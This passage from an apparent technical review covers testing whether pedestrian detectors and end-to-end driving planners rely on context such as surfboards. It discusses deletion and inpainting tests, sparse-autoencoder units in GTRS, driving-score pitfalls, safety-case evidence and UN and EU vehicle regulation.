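Sorting detections by usage alone doesn't show why usage is high. It may be high for one detection because a board covers half the person, and for another because the person is far away and the board is the clearest thing in view.

Several methods group local explanations to find such patterns. *Towards Linking Local and Global Explanations for AI Assessments* (Haedecke, Akila and von Rueden, 2024) proposed concept explanation clusters. The method computes an explanation for each input, then groups inputs that are similar both in their data and in the features that mattered for the prediction. Each group represents a strategy the model uses for part of the data. A related method, Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (Lapuschkin, 2024), groups samples by the combination of concepts the model used. Gradually increasing the number of groups reveals subclasses.

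*Global Properties from Local Explanations with Concept Explanation Clusters* (Haedecke, Akila and von Rüden, 2026) follows up the short 2024 paper on concept explanation clusters with experiments on tables and text. The method found both frequent and rare decision patterns, and the rare ones matter most when testing for reliance on context. Elena Haedecke's dissertation, *Linking Local and Global Explanations for a Human-Centered Model Understanding* (2026), also uses groups of outliers and misclassified inputs to find weaknesses in models.

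These experiments didn't include images, so it is unclear how well the clusters would work for a detector. A tester could describe each "person" detection by its usage of "surfboard", "sea" and "sand", together with the size of the box, and group those descriptions. With the dissertation's other tool, ScrutinAI, analysts work in the opposite direction. They start from an overview of the data and predictions, form a hypothesis, then examine smaller groups and single images. In two automotive case studies, analysts found systematic weaknesses, such as poor performance for objects of certain sizes.

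### Removing the object without leaving traces

As in any deletion test, the score may fall only because the edited picture looks implausible. A second problem, described in *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026), is that the shape of the deleted area may reveal what was there. For example, a smooth, board-shaped patch on the sand could still count as evidence of a board.

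Generative inpainting, which fills the gap with plausible content, reduces both problems. *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context* (2025) used it to replace objects, slightly enlarging each object's outline and enclosing it in a rectangle so that fewer traces of the object remained. But if the rectangle overlaps the person, the edit may change the person as well. The tester should therefore protect the person's pixels and discard pictures where this isn't possible, such as those with a board held in front of the body. The tester should also report how many pictures were discarded, because they may be the ones with the strongest effect.

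Even a clean edit may not remove the concept from the network. According to *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026), vision encoders can potentially infer a missing concept from its surroundings. For example, an encoder might infer "surfboard" from a wetsuit and waves. If the person score stays the same after the edit, the detector may therefore still be relying on the surfboard concept. To check this, the tester compares the activations along the surfboard vector before and after the edit. *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (2026) describes a similar check, which uses a generative model to remove a concept from images of a class and then measures how far the concept's importance score falls.

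Simulation avoids the traces. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) uses the driving simulator CARLA to create traffic scenes that are identical except for one visual concept. The simulator can remove a parked car together with its shadow and reflections, which inpainting may leave behind. But a detector may behave differently on simulated images than on photographs, so results from the simulator need some confirmation on photographs.

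Adding the concept can reveal an influence that removing it doesn't. In two examples from *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025), a network recognised a picture as "driveway" with 69% confidence. Removing a concept from the activations didn't change the predicted class in either example. Adding another concept afterwards changed it to "apartment building" with 22% confidence in one and "runway" with 57% in the other. For a detector, the tester could paint a surfboard beside people in an ordinary street scene and see whether the detector's scores for the people rise.

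### Images that change the prediction

In all these edits, the tester decides what to change. A counterfactual image is a version of the original picture, changed as little as possible, for which the model gives a different prediction. Because the tester doesn't choose the change, such images can reveal a dependence the tester hadn't thought of. *LANCE* (2023), an early stress-testing method, used a language model to alter a description of the picture and an image generator to edit the picture to match.

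Motzkus, Hellert and Schmid (2024), in *CoLa-DCE*, connected counterfactuals to concepts. Their method works in four steps:

1. Find the reference image that is closest to the original in its LRP relevance but has a different predicted class. That class becomes the target.
2. Compute the gradient of the target class in one layer, and select the channels with the largest total gradient.
3. Set the gradient of all other channels to zero. An optional second mask limits each selected channel to the places where its gradient is strongest.
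4. Use this reduced gradient to guide a diffusion model, which generates an image by gradually removing noise, towards the target class.

In one case, a classifier mistook a brambling, a kind of finch, for a junco. The counterfactual image that corrected the mistake showed the bird with a greyer head and an orange chest, which it lacked in the original.

In a test on 1,000 ImageNet pictures using 20 channels, the networks classified the new image as the target class in 82% to 85% of cases. An earlier method that used all channels reached 92% to 96% with the same targets. Using fewer channels makes the change easier to understand but less likely to succeed, although ten channels were still enough in more than 75% of cases for one network.

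Motzkus, Hellert and Schmid lift the restriction to the chosen channels for the last 50 generation steps. They see no meaningful change in the images, yet more of the images reach the target class. Some of the changed predictions therefore depend on details that people can't see and that need not belong to the chosen concepts. The researchers think adversarial changes, tiny alterations that fool a classifier, are unlikely but can't rule them out.

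The method would need considerable adaptation to test the surfboard. It selects channels by their gradient rather than by a concept the tester names, and its experiments used image classifiers. The newer *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) lets users switch named concepts on and off. But it builds the classifier into the image generator, so it explains that classifier and can't directly test an existing detector. For a named companion object, ordinary inpainting is still simpler.

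### People the detector never proposes

A test that starts from successful detections can miss the worst failures. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) placed unchanged objects from COCO pictures on other backgrounds. They tested five detectors, including Faster R-CNN and recent transformer-based ones, on pictures with a single object.

Missed objects increased by 90% to 227%, with the largest increase for Faster R-CNN. These increases are relative, so a detector that had missed 5 objects in 100 would miss about 16 after an increase of 227%. False detections fell by 33% to 61%. The detectors mostly failed to report the objects rather than mislabeling them. Cutting and pasting may account for some of the misses, but Zlotnikov and colleagues also observed the pattern in unedited photographs when they sorted objects by how often they occur in the kind of scene shown.

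Their analysis suggests that the main cause was that the detectors formed fewer valid candidates, rather than lower confidence. A missed person may therefore have no box from which to start a backward pass. SSD scores a fixed set of boxes at every position, so the tester can start from the low "person" score of the box closest to the missed person. In Faster R-CNN, however, the first stage may already have dropped the region. Concept-conditioned maps should therefore accompany a count of missed people in unusual surroundings, which requires annotations but no maps.

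### When context is legitimate evidence

Using context isn't a fault in itself. A distant pedestrian may be only a few pixels wide, and the pavement under those pixels is good evidence that they show a person and not a post. A detector that ignored this evidence would probably miss more people.

A detector's reliance on context is more dangerous when that context can be absent. There is nearly always ground under a pedestrian, but not always a crossing, a pavement or other people. Someone walking along a motorway away from a broken-down car has none of these nearby, and cars are approaching at high speed. If the detector needs them to report a person, it will fail where a miss is most dangerous, even if its average accuracy is excellent.

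For this reason, it matters which 12 people the detector lost in the surfboard example. If they were tiny or mostly hidden, the board may have supplied information that their own pixels did not. The tester can show the edited pictures to viewers who haven't seen the originals. If the viewers can't find the person either, the detector's use of context was reasonable, but if they see a clearly visible adult, the loss is a fault.

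Context can also make a detector report people who aren't there. To check for this, the tester paints out the person and leaves the surfboard. Since nearly all surfboards in COCO appear with people, a detector might well report a person next to a board lying alone on the sand. A similar error in a car's detector could make the car brake for no reason.

Zlotnikov and colleagues found that detection was best when the object and the scene appeared together moderately often, and worse for both rare combinations and the most typical ones. They also trained detectors on pictures with altered contexts. Each did better than the detector trained on the ordinary data, on both the original and the altered test pictures, so reducing a detector's dependence on context need not make it less accurate in ordinary scenes.

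## Tracing concepts in end-to-end driving models

An end-to-end driving model turns camera images directly into a planned path for the car. It may not output pedestrian detections, in which case there is no "person" score from which to start a backward pass. Many of these models score candidate trajectories, which are possible paths over the next few seconds, and select the best one.

*Generalized Trajectory Scoring for End-to-end Multimodal Planning* (Li, Yao et al., 2025) presents GTRS, a model of this kind that won a challenge on the driving benchmark NAVSIM. For each scene, GTRS typically scores 8,192 fixed trajectories and 100 newly generated ones. Separate outputs, called heads, predict different aspects of a trajectory's quality, such as whether it avoids collisions and obeys traffic lights. The model also takes the car's own speed, acceleration and navigation command (left, straight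 or right) as inputs.

Motzkus and Bernhard traced concepts in GTRS and in iPad, a model that repeatedly refines a smaller set of proposed trajectories. They used a sparse autoencoder to find directions in the latent space and then worked out what those directions represented, rather than choosing the concepts beforehand.

### How the sparse autoencoder works

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) sits directly before the scoring module, where each candidate trajectory has its own vector of activations, a. The SAE rewrites this vector in two steps:

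z = top_k(E(a)), â = Dz

The encoder E computes a value for every unit, and top_k keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. Each column of D is one unit's direction in the latent space, so â is a weighted sum of a few directions. Training adjusts only the SAE, not the driving model, to minimise ‖a − â‖². An additional loss term revives units that have stopped activating. The scoring module then receives â in place of a.

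Because the number of active units is limited, the SAE tends to learn a separate unit for each recurring pattern. Suppose two of the layer's activations are (2, 2) whenever there is a car ahead. Two units with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) could reproduce this together, but a single unit with the direction (1, 1) is enough. However, if close cars and red lights nearly always appeared together, one unit might represent both.

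Motzkus and Bernhard trained 12 SAEs on GTRS and selected one with 256 units, 64 of them active at a time. It reproduced 99.5% of the variance in the activations. Some larger SAEs gave better driving scores but spread speed, acceleration and the navigation command over more units. The researchers also expected larger SAEs to memorise individual recordings more easily, since NAVSIM contains several moments from the same drive.

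### Naming the units

Motzkus and Bernhard name a unit by looking for what the scenes where it is most active, or has the highest relevance, have in common. They also group units that activate in the same scenes. One group responded to intersections and lane markings, another to following other road users, and a third to straight roads. Several units responded to a car ahead but differed in their sensitivity to its distance, type and colour. The researchers don't think naming every unit is generally feasible.

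They also removed inputs to see which units changed. In iPad, removing the backward-facing camera changed no activations, and the prediction had no measurable gradient with respect to that camera. This is good evidence that the model ignores the camera, and the evidence doesn't depend on any unit being labeled correctly.

### From a trajectory score to the camera image

To make a map, LRP propagates the selected trajectory's score back to the SAE, where unit i receives the relevance R_i. A CRP mask then keeps only one unit's relevance, and LRP propagates it to the camera image and the car's own state. Since each unit is a separate coordinate, the ambiguity in glCA's filter doesn't arise. But the map explains the model with the SAE inserted, which drives somewhat differently from the original.

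In one of Motzkus and Bernhard's scenes, the model follows a car straight ahead. The camera input shows two moments side by side. Units 191 and 170 both respond to road users in front, but their maps highlight the car at different moments.

Unit 162 responds to yellow road markings at left turns. Its strong activation suggests that the model has detected a possible left turn. But its relevance for the selected trajectory, driving straight, is negative, so it counts as evidence against that trajectory. A list of active units would include unit 162 without showing whether it supported or opposed the selected trajectory.

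Negative relevance for one trajectory still doesn't establish that the unit affected the choice, because the model compares scores. If unit 162 had a relevance of −0.1 for driving straight and −0.1 for turning left, it would lower both scores equally. If it had −0.1 for driving straight and +0.2 for turning left, it would favour the turn by 0.3. A tester should therefore compute

R_i(selected trajectory) − R_i(alternative trajectory)

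which requires one backward pass for each trajectory. Motzkus and Bernhard note that relevance can differ considerably between trajectories, but they don't give unit 162's relevance for a left turn in this scene.

### "Car ahead" and the traffic-light score

To find out which units affect which heads, Motzkus and Bernhard first make a quick estimate from gradients. They then test the most promising units directly, by replacing a unit's activation with its average over the data set and measuring how much the head's output changes:

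I = average of |f_h(z) − f_h(z with z_i set to its average)|

Here f_h is the output of head h. The method keeps a link between a unit and a head if the link's strength exceeds a set fraction of that head's strongest link.

The "car ahead" units affected every head. Some of these effects make sense because a car in front limits progress and creates a risk of collision. For trajectories likely to hit the car in front, the units influenced the two collision-related heads much more strongly. This is better evidence for the label "car ahead" than a set of similar-looking pictures.

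Unit 58, one of the group, also influenced the traffic-light score. Motzkus and Bernhard attribute this to a correlation in the data. They suggest that the model partly uses a close car in front to assess compliance with traffic lights, because such a car often means a queue at a junction. The influence is well supported because they measured it by changing the unit's activation. Their explanation is less certain because unit 58 might also respond partly to traffic lights or junctions.

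A tester could separate the two using traffic jams on motorways, where there are close cars but no traffic lights. If unit 58 is just as active there and still changes the traffic-light score, the model is using the car. If it is active only near junctions, the label is wrong. The tester should also report the size of the change, because the threshold for a link is relative to each head, so a link can pass it even if the output hardly changes.

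### Why the maps can mislead

Motzkus and Bernhard use the pixel maps only as additional evidence for naming units, and they give several reasons for caution.

A unit may represent a concept that has no location, such as lighting, weather or the composition of the whole scene, so there is no correct region to highlight. There may also be "elsewhere" units, which are active when a concept is present but highlight everything except the concept. A tester who named such a unit after the highlighted pixels would mislabel it.

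A unit may also depend mainly on the car's own state. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a planner with a single camera. The researchers combined each of 9,000 images with three navigation commands and two motion histories, and recorded how the SAE's units varied. The image alone accounted for 14% of the variation, and its interactions with the other inputs for another 18%. The remaining 67% came from the command and the motion history. These shares depend partly on which commands and histories the researchers chose, but they show how much a camera map can leave out. A tester can check a single unit by comparing the relevance that reaches the camera with the relevance that reaches the other inputs.

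The network itself can add patterns to an attribution map. In GTRS, the convolutional layers move their filters across a wide image in fixed steps (the stride), and the backward pass amplifies traces of these steps. This produces high relevance in the centre of the image, which may hide the unit's own signal. Averaging the maps of many unrelated units should reveal such a pattern, because it would appear in all of them.

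The last problem concerns the heads for driving rules, which give their highest scores when nothing is wrong. The traffic-light head gives the maximum if there is no traffic light at all. Suppose its output is

f = 5 − 4r

where r is the evidence for running a red light. If r is 0, the score of 5 comes entirely from the constant, and no pixel explains it. If r is 1, the score falls to 1 and the evidence has a relevance of −4. For such heads, Motzkus and Bernhard recommend examining the lowest-scoring cases. They also suggest that future models should score violations directly and invert the result afterwards.

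### Silencing three units

The most striking result is an intervention. Motzkus and Bernhard set three units of GTRS's SAE to zero in every scene. They chose unit 177 because it had a negative influence on several heads, and units 59 and 71 because they were closely correlated with it and also influenced several heads. They then evaluated the newly selected trajectories with the benchmark's own rules instead of the model's predictions:

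| Measure | With SAE | Three units silenced | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score (EPDMS) | 0.496 | 0.593 | +0.096 |
| Stays in the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 | +0.130 |
| Drives in the right direction | 0.894 | 0.965 | +0.070 |
| Keeps enough time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 | +0.066 |
| Causes no collision | 0.918 | 0.972 | +0.054 |
| Obeys traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.000 |
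| Progress along the route | 0.638 | 0.538 | −0.100 |

The altered model also scored higher than the original model without an SAE, which had an overall score of 0.524, but it made much less progress. Motzkus and Bernhard describe the new behaviour as more conservative, with more moderate trajectories replacing risky, fast ones.

The formula for the overall score explains how it can rise while progress falls. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, define the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS) as

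EPDMS = (collisions × drivable area × direction × traffic lights) × (5 · progress + 5 · time to collision + 2 · lane keeping + 2 · comfort₁ + 2 · comfort₂) / 16

Each term lies between 0 and 1. A fast trajectory that leaves the drivable area scores 0, whatever its other terms are. A slow trajectory with a progress of 0.5 and 1 on every other term scores 13.5/16, or 0.84. A stationary car would still score 11/16, or 0.69, if every term except progress were 1. If the model was breaking rules before, almost any change that makes it more cautious could therefore raise its score.

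This makes a control with random units essential, and Motzkus and Bernhard report none. A tester should silence many random sets of three units, matched to the chosen ones in activity and influence, and see how often the score rises by 0.096 or more. Motzkus and Bernhard also don't say that they chose the units on different data from the evaluation data. If they used the same scenes for both, the improvement is probably an overestimate. The scenes used for selection and evaluation should also come from different drives.

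The SAE is another source of uncertainty. With no units silenced, the driving score was 0.418 with a 128-unit SAE and 0.552 with a 1,024-unit SAE, although both reproduced at least 98% of the variance. That difference of 0.134 is larger than the improvement from silencing the three units. The model with the larger SAE even scored higher than the original model. Small changes to this layer evidently have large effects on the score, whether or not they remove a fault.

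Silencing the units may also have repaired damage done by the SAE. Motzkus and Bernhard give only the overall score for the original model, so it isn't clear how often that model left the drivable area. The model with the SAE stayed in the drivable area 75% of the time, while versions of GTRS did so 89% to 99% of the time in Li and colleagues' tests on NAVSIM's difficult scenes. The comparison is rough because Motzkus and Bernhard don't name the set of scenes they used. The overall scores are even harder to compare because EPDMS has an earlier and a corrected version, and some results combine two stages of testing (*DriveFuture*, 2026).

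The published figures also leave out lane keeping and both comfort terms, which make up 6/16 of the formula's weighted average. A more cautious model might well brake harder, and these figures wouldn't show it.

Motzkus and Bernhard describe the result as improved closed-loop behaviour, in which each action changes what the car sees next. NAVSIM is a simpler test, in which the model plans four seconds ahead and gets no feedback while the benchmark carries out the plan. Cao and colleagues compared 83 planners and found that their two-stage score explained 80% of the variation in closed-loop scores. That is a strong relationship across very different planners, but it doesn't guarantee that a small change to one planner will have the same effect on the road as in the benchmark.

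The researchers don't name a concept for any of the three units. The experiment is strong evidence that this layer's units affect driving, but it doesn't test whether the names of other units are right or show what fault the three units represented.

### Related work on driving models

Motzkus, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) compared units better in an earlier study, *Can I Trust My Trajectory Prediction Model?*. They trained an SAE on Wayformer, which uses map data and recent movements, but no camera images, to predict where a road user will go. Of the SAE's 49,152 units, 26,999 were ever active. Unit 6958 was most active in left turns, and raising its activation turned predictions to the left in randomly chosen scenes. This unit also changed the predictions far more than the others they tested.

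That shows the unit's influence on the output, but "left turn" describes a manoeuvre that many different things in a scene could lead to. Other units were harder to name. One seemed to respond to a single scenario, which the researchers take as a sign of overfitting. They also say that thorough benchmarking isn't yet possible because there are no correct explanations or detailed concept annotations to compare with.

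Gagvani and colleagues tested how units responded to visible changes in the scene. They used an image editor to make changes such as turning green lights red or adding stop signs and pedestrians, while keeping the car's speed and command the same. They obtained 615 edited images from 1,000 scenes. They then directly raised the activation of the units that responded most to each edit and recorded the change in braking. If a red light activates a unit that matters for stopping, raising that unit's activation should make the car brake more.

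The direction matched in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% by chance. The correlation between the two effects was 0.17, so one explained only about 3% of the variation in the other. Many units that respond to a red light therefore have little to do with braking for it. The edits were also imperfect. In one picture, the editor deleted several parked cars when it added a stop sign.

In a separate experiment, Gagvani and colleagues used the SAE's units to correct the planner's trajectory scores, which reduced its error by 3.44%. They also tested alternatives to the SAE, a kind of control that the three-unit intervention lacks. The layer's raw activations gave 80% of the same improvement, and an encoder that started from random weights reduced the error by 2.86%, so most of the improvement was possible without the SAE.

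### Units found first and concepts named first

An SAE can reveal patterns that nobody thought to test for, such as a link between the car ahead and the traffic-light score. But as with CRP's channels, a tester who starts from a named concept such as "cyclist" may find no unit for it, or several. If there is no unit, the model may not encode the concept, or the SAE may have lost it.

A test that starts from named concepts can give a negative answer. If a classifier can't recognise the concept from a layer's activations, Schmalwasser and colleagues take this to mean that the model has not sufficiently learned it there. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* follows this approach. The researchers train linear classifiers for chosen concepts and use the resulting directions to steer the model. They first scale each activation by its standard deviation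 σ, so they have to convert the classifier's weights w back before applying them:

s = (w / σ) / ‖w / σ‖

A tester who scales the activations and skips this conversion will steer, or filter relevance, along the wrong direction.

To apply a fixed list of concepts to a model such as GTRS, a tester would have to add the following to Motzkus and Bernhard's method:

1. Labelled scenes, preferably in pairs that differ only in the concept. Concepts such as rain need labels for whole scenes, because there is no area to outline.
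2. A fixed trajectory. Each trajectory has its own activations. If the scenes with cyclists supply braking trajectories and the others supply accelerating ones, the vector will represent braking. GTRS scores the same fixed trajectories in every scene, so the tester can use one of them throughout.
3. A check on the SAE. The tester fits a classifier to the original activations and another to the SAE's reconstruction. If only the first recognises cyclists in new scenes, the SAE has lost the concept. If neither does, the layer probably doesn't encode it in a form that a linear classifier can find.
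4. A rule for concepts that are spread over several units. The tester can either keep the relevance of the whole group or filter along a concept vector in the original activations.
5. A starting output that matches the question. To find out why the model didn't slow down for a cyclist, the tester compares the selected trajectory with a slower one, separately for each head.
6. An intervention on drives that played no part in the earlier steps, with random units or directions as a control, and with progress and comfort reported beside the overall score.

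## What such tests add to a safety argument

A car's approval depends on much more than any single test of its detector. Manufacturers set out the full argument in a safety case, which *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes as a comprehensive and defensible justification of why a system is safe for a particular use in a stated environment.

Many safety cases use Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which draws the argument as a tree. The top box holds the main claim, called a goal. A strategy explains how that goal divides into smaller goals, and the division continues until a piece of evidence supports each goal. Other boxes record the context and assumptions that limit a claim.

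### A branch for concepts

Schwalbe and Schels (2020), in *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation*, drew such a tree for neural networks. They worked at Continental, where Motzkus and colleagues later developed glCA. In their tree, the claim that dangerous faults are unlikely requires evidence that the network performs safely on representative test data, withstands small changes to its input, and uses the correct concepts and relations. They include the requirement about concepts and relations because the space of possible inputs is so complex, and they list concept analysis and attribution among the methods that can support it.

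In a second 2020 paper, *Structuring the Safety Argumentation for Deep Neural Network Based Perception*, Schwalbe and colleagues name four weaknesses of such networks: opacity, poor performance, incorrect internal logic and instability. They argue that a safety case therefore needs diverse evidence. A concept test mainly addresses incorrect logic, so even with an excellent result, most of the safety argument must come from other methods.

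Schwalbe and Schels focus mostly on concepts that a network should use, such as the digits on speed-limit signs. The surfboard is a concept it should not need. One of their example rules also concerns a concept of this kind, requiring pedestrian detection to work equally well whatever colour people's clothes are. Such claims are harder to support, because a few good examples can show that a network is able to use digits, but a claim that it never relies on clothing colour covers every picture it will ever receive.

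They also propose writing rules in terms of a network's concept outputs and then proving formally that the network obeys them, but those outputs can be inaccurate. In their own experiment, they looked for digits inside a traffic-sign classifier with 98.2% accuracy, and their best training set-up for the digit "3" reached an average IoU of only 0.47. A proof about that output could be valid even though the output only roughly matched the digit's area. Better encodings have appeared since 2020, but a proof still needs the same checks on the concept vector as a map does.

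### From a claim to its evidence

Take the claim "pedestrian detection does not depend on accompanying objects". It names no objects and no acceptable amount of dependence, so no test could settle it. A testable version might be: "In daytime city traffic, removing any object on this list makes this version of the detector lose fewer than 1% of the people it detects." The safety case would then need at least the following:

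| What the argument has to show | Main evidence | What a concept test contributes |
|---|---|---|
| The list contains the objects that matter | Counts of objects that often appear with people; failures found on the road | Nothing for objects that nobody named |
| Listed objects do not decide detections | Pictures with and without each object | Shows which pictures to edit, and where |
| The test pictures represent the roads where the car will drive | Analysis of data coverage | Nothing |
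| The detector works for all groups of people | Miss rates by age, clothing, distance and visibility | Possible causes of a high miss rate |
| The car stays safe when the detector misses someone | Closed-loop tests | Nothing directly |

Data coverage matters because a concept test can only use the pictures it has. In *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving*, Wörmann, Bogdoll and colleagues (2022) describe a study in which specialised pedestrian detectors did worse on unfamiliar data sets than general object detectors. They attribute this to a lack of variety in the pedestrian data. In the 2026 *ContextShift* results, detectors missed many more objects when the objects were moved to other backgrounds, which suggests that newer detectors still have this problem. Wörmann and colleagues point out that real recordings can't include a car about to hit someone,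 so testers have to simulate the most dangerous scenes.

Miss rates by subgroup provide separate evidence, because a detector that doesn't rely on any accompanying object could still miss children more often than adults. This difference might not show up in an average over all pedestrians, or in a concept test whose pictures showed mostly adults.

Closed-loop tests show what a missed detection leads to. *The missing link* (2021) offers a template for connecting claims about a perception component to the claim that the whole driving system is acceptably safe. This step needs particular care when a detector relies on context, because a safety case that assumes independent misses would badly underestimate the danger. Suppose that a detector misses 4% of people when an accompanying object is absent. If misses were independent, the chance of missing someone in five pictures in a row, taken over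 about half a second, would be 0.04⁵, or about one in ten million. But someone walking alone on a motorway has no accompanying object in any of the five pictures. If the detector misses them in the first, it will probably miss them in the others too, so the chance stays close to 4%.

The planner may still respond safely, for example because a radar also registered the person. A better driving score isn't enough to show that it does, since GTRS's score rose when Motzkus and Bernhard silenced three units, even though the car made less progress.

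### What a positive finding supports

A map that shows relevance on a forbidden concept is a reason to investigate. It becomes a defect report once an intervention confirms that the detection depends on the concept. The two results can combine in four ways:

| Map for the concept | Detections when the tester removes the object | What the tester can report |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Lost more often than in the control | A defect, with its rate |
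| Clear | Not lost more often | The network uses the concept, but the tested detections do not depend on it |
| Blank | Lost more often than in the control | A defect that the map failed to show |
| Blank | Not lost more often | No dependence found in these pictures |

The first result is strong because one well-checked counterexample can refute a claim that something never happens. To refute a claim that failures stay below a limit, such as 1%, the tester needs a failure rate whose whole confidence interval lies above that limit. Neither refutation requires a perfect concept vector. If the detector loses clearly visible people when the surfboard disappears, and an equally large edit elsewhere has no such effect, the fault is real even if the vector partly represents waves. The vector's quality matters more if the developers then use it to repair the network.

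A defect report still doesn't show how dangerous the fault is. Surfboards rarely appear on motorways, so a 5% loss for surfboards may matter less than a 0.5% loss for an object that most pedestrians have with them. The safety case needs an estimate of how often the car will meet people without the object.

### What a blank map supports

According to Motzkus and colleagues, a map is convincing only if the chosen layer encodes the concept linearly and the model uses that encoding. A blank map may therefore result from a poor concept vector, from relevance that bypassed the layer, or from starting the attribution from the wrong output.

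An example with invented numbers shows how little a blank map proves by itself. A tester examines 100 pairs of a concept and a class, and 20 of them involve a real dependence. The map test finds 60% of the real dependences and raises a false alarm for 10% of the other pairs:

| | Real dependence | No dependence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear map | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Blank map | 8 | 72 | 80 |

A clear map raises the probability that the network depends on the concept from 20% to 60%, which makes an intervention worth the effort. A blank map lowers it from 20% to 10%, which helps in deciding what to test first but falls far short of showing that the network doesn't depend on the concept.

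A tester can estimate how sensitive the test is by planting faults. They train copies of the detector on pictures in which a particular object always appears with people, use interventions to confirm that each copy depends on the object, and count how often the map test reveals this dependence. If the test finds 20 out of 20 planted faults, its sensitivity is probably at least 86%, since a less sensitive test would find all 20 less than 5% of the time. This figure may be too high for natural faults, because planted ones may be stronger and so easier to find.

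Interventions can support the claim of independence more directly. If the true rate of lost detections were 1%, the chance of no losses in 299 independent pictures would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. A tester who edits 299 randomly chosen pictures and loses no detections can therefore claim a rate below 1% with 95% confidence. Since editing alone can cause a lost detection, it is safer to plan for one loss, which requires 473 pictures.

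This covers one object. For 20 objects, the tester needs higher confidence for each to keep the overall chance of a false pass below 5%. That takes 597 pictures per object without a loss, or 11,940 in total. Maps can't reduce this number because the sample has to be random, but they can reveal defects before anyone does a full count.

All this evidence could be combined into one probability that the detector is safe, but *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (2021) warns against taking such figures at face value. In its example, a probability calculated by combining evidence in a GSN tree counts only as a claim or an upper bound. Such a figure is even less reliable for concept tests because their results are related. One poor set of surfboard pictures can spoil the vector, the map and the concept usage at once, so three favourable results may amount to a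 single piece of evidence.

### The danger of false assurance

Some critics think that attribution maps do more harm than good in driving. *Vision-Language Fusion for Real-Time Autonomous Driving* (Patapati, Srinivasan and Ambati, 2025) cites randomisation studies in which maps did not change when the network's weights did. It also cites a review by Shahin Atakishiyev and colleagues for cases where Grad-CAM highlighted road edges that the driving model had not used, which could give users a "false sense of security". This evidence is second-hand, but it agrees with the border experiment of Achtibat and colleagues, in which people were most confident about maps they interpreted little better than chance.

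The criticism applies fully to a concept-conditioned map presented alone. Such a map may be even more persuasive than an ordinary one because it has a label. A viewer who sees a bright patch labelled "pedestrian's head" will easily believe that the detector recognised a head. Controls and interventions answer much of the criticism because they can show that the map is wrong.

A model that produces an action and a verbal reason in the same pass can still give a reason that doesn't match the cause of the action. It could brake because of a parked car and generate the words "pedestrian ahead". Patapati and colleagues prefer such models and say that using a single pass eliminates these mismatches. Their 16 experiments with altered versions of their model measure driving success and route efficiency, but none tests whether the stated reasons match the causes of the actions. A verbal reason should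 therefore be tested with the same kind of intervention as a map.

Two ideas from work on safety cases help prevent false assurance. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) stresses that a measurement must address the safety concern it is meant for. A localisation score, for instance, should not be listed as evidence that detections don't depend on context, however high it is. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) requires a separate argument that the methods behind the evidence are sound, to account for uncertainty in the safety case as a whole. The vector checks, random-vector controls and planted faults belong in that argument, so that a reviewer can judge the test separately from its result.

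### Standards and law

ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, concerns hazards caused by malfunctions. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020) found that the standard didn't address the special characteristics of components that learn from data. Borg (2019) reported that automotive experts at a series of workshops in Sweden thought that much of it conflicted with the nature of deep networks.

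Newer documents cover more of this subject. ISO 21448:2022 covers the safety of the intended functionality, including hazards from a system that works as designed but isn't good enough for the situation. A detector that finds a person only when a surfboard is present would be an example, since nothing in it has broken. ISO/PAS 8800:2024 deals with artificial intelligence in road vehicles. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* points out that safety standards require developers to understand a function's insufficiencies. A concept test can contribute to that understanding, as can any other method that reveals how a network fails.

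The United Nations is changing its rules on automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle regulation documents, lists two linked texts, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. After the vote on the rules in June 2026, UN News (2026) reported that manufacturers must have audited safety management systems, show that their automated driving system poses no unreasonable risk, and monitor its performance on the road. Their test environments, including virtual ones, must meet strict credibility criteria. The edited and simulated pictures in a concept test would presumably need a similar justification.

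Regulation No. 185 isn't in force yet. According to a notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July, it will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object.

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* explains that manufacturers will have to submit a safety case with claims, arguments and evidence. Minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) confirm that the rules rely more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring in service than on fixed tests with pass marks. According to a summary on the same page, the draft guidance on the rules covers simulation credibility, the structure of the safety case and confirmatory testing. The summary doesn't mention explanation methods, though it could easily omit such a detail. In 2024, Motzkus and colleagues expected upcoming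 regulations to demand transparency and interpretability from AI components. Under the UN approach, manufacturers can present such evidence in the safety case, but they have less incentive to do so than if the rules specifically required it.

Approval authorities may also struggle to judge evidence from concept tests. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*, a UN working group on AI in vehicles was proposed partly because these authorities lack a frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers develop AI functions. The group now has until June 2027 to submit its reference document, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Until then, reviewers have little official guidance on what makes a concept test good enough.

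*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (current consolidated version dated 24 March 2026) sets the type-approval procedures for fully automated vehicles. The EU AI Act of 2024 exempts vehicles under type approval from most of its direct duties for high-risk systems. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules for AI safety components. A duty to explain a detector's outputs would therefore most likely reach car makers through type approval.

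### How to report a test

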